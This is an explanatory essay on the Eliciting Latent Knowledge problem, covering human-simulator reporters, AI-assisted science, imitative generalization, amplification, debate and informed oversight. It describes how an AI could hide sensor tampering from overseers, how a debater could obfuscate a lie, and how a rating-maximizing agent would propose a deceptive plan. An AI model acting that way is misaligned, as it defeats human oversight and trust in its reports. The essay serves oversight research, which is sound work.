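The owner would probably accept the plan whether the figure was 0.97 percent or zero. The difference matters more when the human has a reason to be suspicious. In another of ARC's examples, a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. The vault has a 1 percent chance of stopping him and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. If the diamond looks safe on the video, these two explanations are equally likely, so the human puts the chance of tampering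 at 50 percent.

In the same example, some plans have a harmless-looking feature, such as reading one location in memory over and over, which can corrupt the locations next to it. The predictor accounts for this and gives those plans a 49 percent chance of tampering. The human can see the feature but doesn't know what it does, so she leaves her estimate at 1 percent. The predictor predicts that the diamond will look safe in half of these cases. The human simulator splits that half evenly between tampering and a successful defense, so it reports a 25 percent chance of tampering, while the translator reports 49 percent.

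ARC doesn't say how thoroughly this human has checked for known methods of tampering. Suppose she now checks for the hundred methods, again treating each as equally likely. Three clean checks lower the probability of tampering only from 50 to 49 percent, so the owner would presumably still reject the plan. A hundred clean checks lower it to zero. She then concludes that the vault must have stopped the robber, and the owner accepts the plan.

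### An operator as surprised as the observer

The operator provides the labels, so a reporter that learns to predict them might simulate him instead of the observer. This sounds better, because he knows what his plan is for. If the plan exploits flaw 9, a simulated operator would remember choosing flaw 9.

But nobody could have chosen the memory attack on purpose. Christiano and colleagues consider this in a footnote. A human operator who entered those actions would probably have hit on them by chance, without knowing what they would do. The reporter would then be simulating an operator who is as surprised as the observer, and who would look at the normal video and label the diamond safe.

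If an attack takes 50 steps, with ten options at each step and only one that works, a person choosing at random would succeed once in 10^50 attempts. ARC concedes that chance is not the most likely explanation for a successful attack, but still finds it very plausible that a trained reporter would behave as if it were, because nothing so improbable ever happens in training.

The most likely explanation may be worse, for example that somebody assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is now choosing the actions. A reporter that drew this conclusion might predict the label that AI would enter, and we would have no reason to expect that label to be true.

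### A human who says "I can't tell"

A wise human would allow for ways to tamper with a camera that nobody has thought of. She could reserve part of her probability of tampering for these unknown methods, and checks for known methods would not reduce that part. Suppose she reserves a fifth of her initial 1 percent. After a hundred clean checks, the probability of tampering is then 0.2 percent instead of zero. In the example with the robber, where a successful defense is also unlikely, the probability of tampering is 0.2/1.2, or about 17 percent.

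The owner might well hesitate at 17 percent, but not at 0.2 percent. To reach even odds in the ordinary case, she would have to start out believing that unknown tampering is as common as no tampering. That belief would be far too pessimistic about plans in general, but it may be reasonable for plans that a powerful search has picked because they look good on camera.

Suppose she says "I can't tell" about every plan she cannot follow. The reporter that simulates her would no longer vouch for the memory attack or the alien regularity, and an owner who rejected every plan that got this answer would be safe from both. This is better than a reporter that confidently says "yes".

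The drawback is that good plans get the same answer. Suppose the search offers 100 plans that look safe on video but that no human can follow. Ninety protect the diamond and ten steal it. The owner can reject all 100, but he may then have nothing that stops a sophisticated robber. Or he can pick one at random and face a 10 percent chance of losing the diamond. A well-calibrated human who gave each plan a 10 percent chance of theft wouldn't help him choose between them either. The direct translator would identify the ten thefts if the predictor represents them correctly.

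Christiano and colleagues don't require an honest reporter to explain how an unfamiliar plan works. It may attribute an outcome to chance or to something beyond human understanding. But they want it to distinguish people who are safe from people who only look safe, even when we don't understand the reasons in either case.

In one example, someone asks at 7:06 whether a chair is the one he was sitting on a minute ago. If somebody secretly swapped it for an identical chair at 7:05, the reporter can leave out how it was done, especially if the method is beyond human understanding. But it must not say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. In another example, Bob picks a random number and says 7. Tiny machines in his brain influenced the choice, but "randomness" is still an acceptable explanation because people never had a better one. If Bob names Paris as the capital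 of France, people do have an explanation, which is that he learned it and remembers it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and supplies the answer, the reporter must not say that he learned it in school.

By this standard, "the diamond is gone, and you wouldn't understand how" is a good answer to the memory attack, but "I can't tell" is not, because the predictor can determine whether the diamond is gone.

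Training may also not produce a simulated human with the right doubts. In the operator's data, every theft uses a method that some human thought of, so a plan that passes all hundred checks is always safe. A reporter that gave each of the 9,500 safe cases a 0.2 percent chance of being unsafe would lose about 28 bits, and one that gave them all even odds would lose 9,500. Training therefore discourages general caution. A reporter that simulated a human with doubts only about plans she cannot follow would lose nothing, because the training set has no such plans, but this also means that no label would teach the reporter to express those doubts.

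Trainers keep only cases that people can label with confidence, which could make this worse. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest was to hide random parts of the input from the reporter to try to make human simulation harder. ARC worried that training would then produce a simulator that gives its best guess at the label, assuming the human was confident enough for the case to enter the training set.

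The same assumption would remove the wise human's doubt. Suppose she would say "I can't tell" about a certain plan 90 percent of the time, "safe" 9 percent of the time and "stolen" 1 percent of the time. Assuming that she gave a definite answer raises the probability of "safe" to 90 percent. The reporter would then call the plan safe, even though she would do so only 9 percent of the time.

Trainers could deal with this by including plans that nobody can understand and accepting "I can't tell" as a label. The reporter might then learn to express the simulated human's doubt faithfully, but it would still give the memory attack and a sound plan the same answer, because she couldn't tell them apart without learning the physics.

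## A reporter that simulates a human who learned more science

In the next training method, Christiano and colleagues would use AI assistants to extend people's understanding of physics. Those people would then operate the vault, try to hide thefts from observers, and label the results.

### Labels from people who know the physics

Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean everything people normally do to improve their picture of the world, including running experiments, reading books and thinking through arguments. A lesson adds variables to the Bayes net or changes how its variables are linked. People would learn too slowly on their own to keep up with the predictor, so AI assistants would propose hypotheses, design experiments and explain the findings. The lessons could take place while the predictor is still training.

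An assistant might mislead its pupils. Debate and amplification are two proposals for preventing this, and ARC assumes that some such method works. Under that assumption, the assistants do science and describe the results honestly, as well as their abilities and the budget allow. This favors the builder, because the breaker can't win by pointing to a dishonest assistant.

Suppose the lessons cover the fact about transistors that the memory attack exploits. An operator can now plan that attack. He corrupts the camera's memory, removes the diamond, and answers "no" when asked whether it is still on its pedestal. The thorough human who checks all hundred software flaws finds nothing and answers "yes", so training penalizes a reporter that simulates her.

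Suppose 10,000 training cases include 500 thefts that use software flaws and 100 that use newly learned physics. The thorough reporter catches the 500 but can't distinguish the 100 from the 9,400 cases in which the diamond is safe. Even if it gives all 9,500 of these cases the best single probability of theft, about 1 percent, its penalty is about 800 bits. The direct translator has almost no penalty if the predictor represents the thefts correctly.

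The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a judge who took the same lessons. This reporter does its best inference in the extended human net, which contains every idea the operators used, so its answers match the operators' labels. It also answers correctly about the memory attack, which is a real improvement for the owner. It fails only on attacks that use knowledge the lessons left out, and ARC has to explain why the lessons would leave anything out.

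### What the budget leaves out

The predictor got its knowledge from gradient descent, which makes any change that reduces the prediction error, whether or not the parameters it adjusts represent a concept people have named. People improve their own model through changes they understand. Christiano and colleagues see no particular reason why the two processes should take the same effort to acquire the same knowledge. Either could take less effort, depending on the knowledge. A teacher can explain a one-line law of motion in an afternoon. A network can learn to recognize faces from photographs, but nobody could turn its parameters into a rule people could apply by hand.

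ARC's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shape into which a protein folds. A model that can also break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does could easily cost much more to train than a more powerful future version of AlphaFold that only predicts. Biologists might then find that their best way of predicting living systems is to train large networks, and they might know nothing about those networks except that they predict well.

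ARC offers no measurement to support this intuition about cost. Cost matters because ARC wants a competitive method, one that adds little to the cost of training the AI and ideally a smaller share of it as the AI gets bigger.

Suppose training the predictor takes 100 units of computation and the owner has 10 more to use on lessons. The predictor's forecasts rely on 1,000 facts that people don't know. Nine hundred of them take 0.01 units each to discover and teach, and the other hundred take 5 units each. The owner can cover the 900 with 9 units, but the remaining unit isn't enough for any of the others. Covering all 1,000 would take 509 units, about five times as much as training the predictor.

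The bad reporter does its best inference in the best human-understandable net that the budget allows. It answers every training question correctly, as far as the people and their assistants can tell. It gives a false answer when a plan hides a theft using one of the hundred facts that nobody had the budget to learn, such as the alien regularity.

Unlike the earlier counterexamples, this one depends on the money and time that lessons take. An owner with unlimited amounts of both might keep paying for lessons. An owner could also restrict the predictor to concepts people already have, but it would forecast less well. A rival who skipped both the lessons and the restriction would have the more capable system, which gives owners an incentive to skip them. ARC wants a method that doesn't create this incentive.

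### Could people learn whatever gradient descent learns?

A builder could reply that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Christiano and colleagues accept that a good argument for this would undermine their counterexample, but they don't see how the argument would go. They also don't see how it would show that a breaker's answers were contradictory if the breaker kept saying "no" when asked whether people could learn some feature of the world from a given experiment.

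The builder would have to describe a procedure that turns whatever a network has learned into concepts people can reason with, and show that it takes only a small fraction of the compute used to train the network. The procedure would have to work within that limit for every network that gradient descent might produce. Showing that an explanation exists would not be enough, because a network is a finite list of arithmetic operations that someone with unlimited time could in principle follow step by step. People would also need to understand the concepts well enough to plan a theft with them, because a theft that nobody can plan never gets a correct label.

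A narrower claim might be enough, because the owner needs people to understand only the knowledge that could be used to hide a theft, which may be a small part of what the predictor represents. But nobody knows in advance which part that is, and a search over plans could find one that exploits a single gap in people's understanding.

No experiment could establish a claim about every possible network, but experiments can show how much of a machine's knowledge people have learned so far.

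### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

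They represent a concept as a direction v in the space of the network's internal activations. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations and prefers one of them. Let a⁺ₜ be the activations at step t of the preferred continuation and a⁻ₜ those at the same step of a worse one. Schut and colleagues look for a v with few nonzero entries such that

v · a⁺ₜ ≥ v · a⁻ₜ  at every step t.

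Such a v measures something more present throughout the plan AlphaZero chose than in the plan it rejected. If the inequality is reversed, v measures something less present throughout the chosen plan.

The concepts then went through two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of the relevant positions. This removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. The second kept only concepts that were better explained by patterns in AlphaZero's games than by patterns in human games. It removed 27.1 percent of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the original concepts.

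Each grandmaster then attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, with no explanation in words, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
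| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero instead moves it first to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, which makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. Players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmaster who saw this concept called it useful but "not natural".

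Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, which seems too small because these counts imply at least 0.3. Even with the larger error, the gain would be more than two standard errors above zero.

The trial is good evidence that experts can pick up some machine knowledge from a few examples, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the particular concepts. No comparison group practiced without AlphaZero's solutions, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first puzzles may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The grandmasters also never knew which concept a puzzle illustrated. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test,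 in which the learner predicts whether a given machine concept applies to a new chess position.

The first filter matters most for ARC's argument. Every available student may have already known some of the concepts it removed, so the 97.6 percent doesn't measure what people can't learn. But the trial covered only concepts that a weaker network had already learned from examples. In the vault, the dangerous plans would rely on concepts that the lessons had failed to teach.

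Chess players also get to test what they have learned. In *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, a leading Go player describes learning from AI as developing a gut feeling rather than reasoning through each move. A reliable gut feeling would be good enough for labeling videos of the vault. But Go players can check their gut feelings against who wins the game. Someone labeling the videos couldn't check theirs this way, because the camera would still show a diamond after a successful theft.

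### Explanations and proofs

Putting a machine's knowledge into words doesn't always help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, measure the effect of an explanation as

E = τₑₓ − τₕ,

where τₑₓ is the average score on new problems of people who studied the machine's explanation, and τₕ is the average score of a separate group who studied only examples. The participants had to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that would rule out the most possibilities. They then faced two problems with the same structure, finding a clog in a system of pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

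Explanations written by language models gave no advantage over studying the examples. Short explanations by experts helped only people who had started with higher scores. Yet language models acting as judges had rated the machine-written explanations as better. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may be better teachers, but a builder who relied on AI-assisted lessons would still be wise to judge the assistants by what their pupils can do afterwards. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes testing whether scientists taught by an AI can solve problems or design experiments that were beyond them before. An operator who planned the memory attack after a physics lesson would pass this test.

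In mathematics, AI now finds results faster than people can understand them. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and came with no paper in English. Other mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers the next day. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version runs to about 60,000 pages, though Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary.

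Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distill the proof's ideas, so a delay of a few weeks is no evidence that people can't learn them. Torres also cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who sees the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so the ideas may be more familiar than the proof's length suggests. If so, the proof resembles the software flaw more than the alien regularity, because people have the concepts but lack the time to work through them all.

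Mathematicians can also trust the result before they understand it, because the checker confirms that the code proves a precise formal statement. The vault's owner has no such statement to check. The statement would have to define "the diamond is on its pedestal" in terms of the predictor's variables, and anyone who could write that definition would already have most of the direct translator.

Understanding limits the pace of everyday research too. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI makes them about 50 percent more productive at mathematics, even though it can often do in minutes what used to take them hours. They say this is mainly because AI is still bad at some parts of the work. But they add that as long as doing mathematics includes understanding it, a person can only go so fast, however good AI becomes.

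The difference between the resources needed for learning and for understanding is easiest to see in very small networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. Gradient descent can train networks of this size with very little compute, but *AlgZoo* reports that the largest one the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. A labeler doesn't need full understanding, since an operator could use a fact about transistors without accounting for every parameter of the predictor. Still, this somewhat supports ARC's guess that learning can take far fewer resources than understanding.

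### Searching for a better human model

Imitative generalization, the third method Christiano and colleagues consider, would use gradient descent's ability to find knowledge to improve people's own model of the world. It searches through possible changes to the human's Bayes net for the one that would let people make the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find implausible. A person would then adopt that change, operate the vault and label the results.

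Let z be a proposed change, and let D be a set of records, each with a situation x and what was later observed, y. The search looks for

z\* = argmax over z of [ log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z) ],

where the sum runs over all the records in D. P(z) is the probability the human gives to z before seeing the records. P(y | x, z) is the probability she would give to y in situation x if she accepted z. Nobody could ask her about every z, so a model learns to imitate both judgments and the search uses the model. She never has to study all the records herself.

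A small example with made-up numbers has 200 records of plans that repeatedly read one memory location. In half of them, a clock in view of the camera showed that the picture had froze​n. The pictures froze mostly when the camera's chip was warm, and the lights in the room happened to be on in exactly the records where the chip was warm. The table shows how many bits each change takes, and the search picks the lowest total.

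| Proposed change | Cost of implausibility | Loss on the records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Repeated reading corrupts nearby memory when the chip is warm | 20 | 57 | 77 |
| Repeated reading corrupts nearby memory when the lights are on | 40 | 57 | 97 |

Without any change, she gives even odds on all 200 records and loses one bit on each. With either the chip explanation or the lights explanation, she predicts with 95 percent confidence, is right on 190 records, and loses 57 bits in total. The two explanations fit the records equally well, but she gives the chip explanation a one-in-a-million chance of being true and the lights explanation a one-in-a-trillion chance. That is a difference of 20 bits, so the search picks the chip explanation.

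Now suppose a plan heats the chip at night, with the lights off. She expects the picture to freeze, so she doesn't take an undisturbed video as proof that the diamond is safe. A network trained directly on the records might have learned to base its predictions on the lights, in which case it would predict that the camera works.

Christiano and colleagues call this method even more speculative than AI-assisted science. A useful change may be too large for a person to take in, so in practice AI assistants would have to help her use it. But if the method works, it finds the best human model that any kind of search can find within the budget, including changes that science would have been too slow to reach. People with that model could label some thefts that the science-educated judge would miss, and a reporter simulating that judge would get those cases wrong.

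### A model with no "diamond" in it

The builder hopes that the search will add to the human net without changing the familiar parts. The human would learn how transistors behave and still know what a diamond is. Christiano and colleagues argue that in the worst case the best net has none of the old variables, and it is unclear how the human could use it to answer questions about anything except the observations. They call this an ontology mismatch.

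This could happen because the formula's second term rewards only the prediction of recorded observations. The first term favors changes she finds plausible, but with enough data the second can outweigh it. Suppose an unreadable model takes ten million bits to write down, and she gives it a probability of 2 to the power of minus ten million. If it saves a tenth of a bit on each of a billion records, it gains 100 million bits on the second term, far more than the ten million it loses on the first.

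Suppose this model includes the alien regularity. She enters the thousands of actuator timings and temperature changes, and the model correctly predicts that the video will show a diamond on the pedestal. When someone asks whether the diamond is really there, she doesn't know which of these numbers are relevant. She can leave the label blank, so that the training set has no example of this attack, or she can rely on the video and wrongly write "yes".

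The search might also keep a variable named "diamond" but change what it means. The variable could represent where the diamond is in one version of the model and whether the camera will show a diamond in another. Both versions can predict the same videos, so she can't use the records to tell them apart. She couldn't use the records to tell the chip from the lights either, but there she could rely on her sense of what was plausible. Here she would have to judge whether the variable is connected to the rest of the model in the way a diamond should be, and she can't read the rest of the model. ARC considers an unnoticed change in meaning worse than a missing variable, because she would then label the theft as safe with full confidence.

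Some kinds of mismatch are more likely than others. People might think in terms of solid objects and fluids while the AI models the world as atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but unlikely, and think science might well keep up with gradient descent in such a case. An AI might also predict the long-term future from principles about whole societies that leave out what any individual believes or wants. ARC worries most about cases where the model represents reality well through a messy mix of correlations and habits of thought that people have no words for. ARC also finds it plausible that AI systems mostly use human concepts, and says that nobody knows enough to be confident.

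Chess gives some grounds for optimism. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that many human chess concepts can be recovered accurately from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Gradient descent evidently produced much of the knowledge that people have. But to recover a concept this way, researchers need its correct value in many positions. They can work these values out in chess because the whole board is visible, but they have no such labels for the alien regularity.

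An unreadable model may be easier to understand than it was to find. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens who simulate our universe giving us the simulation's code and enough computing power to run it. Discovering those rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, we could watch it produce a video of ourselves walking around and look for the parts of the simulation that correspond to people and objects. The right correspondence might "click into place" within a few years.

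That would still be too slow to do for every model, but ARC hopes that a description of how people would recognize the right correspondence could become a training objective for the reporter. The description has to work for any model the search might find, and ARC doesn't have one. Until it does, people still have to train a reporter on the cases they are sure about, which don't include the alien regularity.

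## A reporter that predicts the judgment of humans aided by AI

If an owner can't teach people everything the predictor has learned, AI assistants could help those people judge each plan instead. Nobody in the group has to understand the whole plan, as long as the members can divide the work and combine the results. The two best-known ways to do this are iterated amplification, which Christiano developed, and debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018.

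### One question split into parts

Suppose a person must judge whether the diamond will still be on its pedestal after a plan of 10,000 actions. She can't follow that many, so she asks three smaller questions. Does the predicted video show the diamond? Do any of the actions interfere with the camera? Do any let somebody reach the pedestal?

She gives each question to an assistant. The one with the camera question splits it into a question for each of the hundred known software flaws. The answers show that the plan exploits only flaw 9, in actions 212 to 230. The assistant with the pedestal question finds that action 231 unlocks the door. She concludes that she can't trust the video and that the diamond is probably gone, although nobody has studied more than a small part of the plan.

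Amplification trains these assistants in rounds:

1. A person answers questions that she can handle alone, and a model learns to imitate her.
2. She takes harder questions, splits them, gives the parts to copies of the model, and combines the answers.
3. A new model learns to give her combined answers directly, without splitting anything.
4. She replaces the old copies with copies of the new model and takes on harder questions still.

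If every question splits into ten parts, the first model stands in for one person and the second for a person with ten helpers. The third stands in for a person whose ten helpers have ten helpers each, 111 people in all. Christiano calls the limit of this process HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". The hope is that the models stay trustworthy because a person put together every answer they learned from, using parts she could judge.

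### One question argued by two AIs

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides who wins. Suppose one AI claims that the diamond is safe. Its opponent replies that actions 212 to 230 exploit flaw 9. The first AI answers that the manufacturer has fixed flaw 9, and the opponent points out that the fix came with version 4 of the software, while this camera runs version 3. The judge looks up the version number and declares the opponent the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example about reviewing code, in which the whole dispute also depends on a version number.

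The judge follows only one path through the tree of sub-questions and relies on the opponent to steer toward the weakest point. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can check only short arguments can settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But perfect play may require unlimited computing power.

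### What the reporter learns to predict

The owner can use either method to label training data. A reporter trained on those labels may be the direct translator, or it may compute what the group would conclude about each case. A reporter of the second kind can reach the group's verdict without running the tree or the debate, just as the model in step 3 above can answer without splitting questions. When it answers "Is the diamond still there?", it is predicting what people with these assistants would say.

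Christiano has also proposed deliberately building an agent that does something like this. An approval-directed agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest if she thought about it at length, rather than pursuing a goal of its own. This is attractive because a thoughtful overseer would presumably give a low rating to any action that deceived her or took control away from her. The agent could also help her think, so that her ratings improve as the agent does.

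An approval-directed agent is meant to simulate a better-informed human, whereas a reporter in ELK has failed if it does this. But both designs give the same bad result if the overseer would still be wrong after thinking for much longer. For example, someone who didn't know the physics would still be wrong about the memory attack.

This is why Christiano and colleagues believe that ELK remains unsolved even if amplification and debate work as hoped. Before he worked on ELK, Christiano spent some time looking for obstacles to the two methods, and he came to think the most severe ones arise even in that case.

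The term "human simulator" therefore covers much more than a reporter that imitates an ordinary labeler. Many entries in the 2022 ELK contest proposed having AI assist humans. The Alignment Research Center replied that it already had this in mind, and that by "human simulator" it meant a model that simulates the limit of a process in which AI helps humans train another AI, which helps humans train another, and so on.

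The process improves people's judgment in many ways, but it can also pass on a mistake. If the first assistant misses the memory attack, the people who rely on it may label the attack safe, and the next assistant learns from their labels.

ARC concedes that a simulator of the limit might be too slow or too complex for training to find, or might answer every question correctly, and that either would be good for the owner. But ARC says it would take a new argument to show that this simulator is complex and to ensure that the complexity matters for predicting the training data.

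Whether the group is right about every question depends largely on what its assistants can see. If they see only the video and the actions, the group is limited by what its members jointly know and how well they reason. If none of them knows the physics behind the memory attack, dividing the question among them won't reveal that physics, so they would have to learn it within the computing budget for science.

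### Errors that neither debater can find

Even a group with enough knowledge may fail to use it, because a debater can lie in a way that its opponent can't expose. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a number x that is the product of two very large secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the square root of x, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but neither debater knows which. The opponent picks a range to challenge, with a one in ten chance of picking the right one, and the dishonest debater divides the chosen range into ten again.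 After six rounds, the chance that the opponent has picked the right range every time is one in a million.

The judge can't reject all arguments of this kind, because an honest debater might defend a real prime in the same way. Similarly, a debater in the vault example might have good reason to think that a plan ends in theft without knowing which of the 10,000 actions are responsible. Its opponent could then claim that each piece of the plan is harmless.

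### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve this by no longer requiring the opponent to find the error. One AI, the prover, makes a claim and defends it. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the defense is to be true.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is "yes". The prover earns a small reward if its answer matches a random draw from that probability.
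2. The prover says whether the probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims. A random draw from these, combined by an agreed rule, gives a new answer to the question. The prover gains if the estimator's earlier probability was off in the direction it named, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
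4. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 for it with higher stakes. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

In the example with the primes, the estimator can predict that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with a 10 percent chance for each. The prover has to pick a range where this estimate is badly wrong, but it can't find the factor either. It will probably pick an empty range, where the estimator was off by only 10 percentage points. If it splits that range and tries again, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover earns almost nothing, and it also misses the initial reward because the estimator correctly predicted from the start that x was not prime.

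The protocol works only for arguments that don't depend too heavily on any one part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of changing, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If a claim requires ten sub-claims all to be true, one error is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 10.

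For a debate of depth d, their main theorem gives two bounds:

honest prover's expected payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

any prover's average payoff ≤ P(the prover's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η

The first bound holds on nearly all questions, against any estimator, if the prover can answer every sub-question correctly and its way of splitting the question is ρ-stable. The second bound needs neither assumption. For every prover, however dishonest, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff within this bound. The estimator can make the margin η smaller by using more computation. A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one could.

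A second theorem extends this result to training. Suppose each of the two assumptions fails on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and training reaches a state close enough to equilibrium, in which the prover does its best against an estimator that adapts to it. Then the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, the prover would be right on more than 95 percent of questions, but the theorem would require each assumption to fail on at most one question in 25,600, which is a demanding requirement for a real system.

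The estimator's computation also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. An earlier preprint's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem, which the current version corrects.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average guarantee with one that holds for each question. In its protocol, the first AI loses at once if its argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, its opponent picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters to the conclusion. If the first AI's original answer was wrong, one debate over d levels of sub-claims exposes it with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever that AI does. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give a 95 percent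 chance of exposing a wrong answer. By contrast, if each claim rests on 99 sub-claims, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 of them.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats the human judge as a black box, which answers questions but doesn't reveal how it reaches the answers.

These results are of limited help with the vault. An AI can show that a plan is a theft by pointing to flaw 9, and that argument is very stable because it needs only one sub-claim. To show that a plan is safe, the AI might argue that it uses none of the hundred flaws. One hidden exception would overturn that argument, so ρ is 100 and random checks save no work over checking every flaw. Splitting the hundred into halves, then quarters, and so on doesn't help, because seven rounds with ρ = 2 multiply to 128. Unless the honest AI finds a more stable argument, it loses under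 a strict limit on ρ, and the owner rejects a safe plan.

The theorems also use human judgment as their standard of truth. They cover questions where people could check a complete argument for the right answer, step by step, given time to read it. The software flaw fits this description, and so does the memory attack once people know the physics, but the alien regularity doesn't, at least within the owner's budget.

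*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) suggests why such cases might be common. It argues that when an AI such as AlphaFold seems to solve problems that are intractable in general, it has probably learned something about which cases nature produces, and that research on overseeing AI should therefore focus on learning. Such knowledge may not come with an argument that a judge could check.

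### Judges who haven't read the story

Some experiments have tested debate when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about a text that the judge hadn't read, though the debaters could show the judge short quotes from it. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when they heard instead from a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

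Khan and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with language models as the debaters. Human judges got 88 percent right and weaker language models acting as judges got 76 percent, compared with 60 and 48 percent without help. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors with human consultants occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can bring that evidence up.

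These results are encouraging for cases where a debater can supply evidence the judge lacks. But the judges in these experiments could read a quote and understand it. In the vault example, the missing evidence is in the predictor's internal state, and a quote from it would be a list of numbers. A debater could say that the numbers mean the diamond is gone, but the judge would need some way to check that translation.

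People also have little experience with these methods outside research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production. Li and colleagues do mention large-scale mathematics training that resembles debate, in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism.

### Assistants that read the predictor's state

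If the assistants can read the predictor's internal state, the group may be able to catch attacks that it could never detect from the video and actions alone. Before ELK, Christiano worked on this under the name "informed oversight", the problem of finding out everything an AI knows about how good its proposed action is.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents. Suppose an agent proposes an action y, whose true value is U(y), and the overseer rewards the agent with a rating B(y). If the agent can't predict how B(y) will differ from U(y), then B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the agent, and the agent does best by proposing the action it expects to be most valuable.

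Suppose the overseer rates a plan with a 90 percent chance of protecting the diamond at 0.90, and the memory attack at 0.95. The agent knows the attack is worth 0, so it can predict that the rating is 0.95 too high. An agent that maximizes its rating will propose the attack.

Arbital points out that being smarter than the agent isn't enough to prevent this. An agent that multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the result, but a much smarter overseer who sees only the result may not. The overseer could look at the agent's thoughts, but then she would have to understand how the agent works.

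Looking for signs of deceit wouldn't be enough either, because the vault's search procedure can find a plan that fools the overseer without any part of the system computing how to fool her. She needs to know what the predictor represents about the diamond.

Christiano's notion of universality is an attempt to say how much a group would have to understand. Roughly, a group is universal if it is better informed than any computation not much smaller than itself, however one reads that computation's beliefs. To make "better informed" precise, let E be our own expectations, E₁ the group's, and E₂ the beliefs we attribute to the predictor. The group dominates the predictor if

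E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

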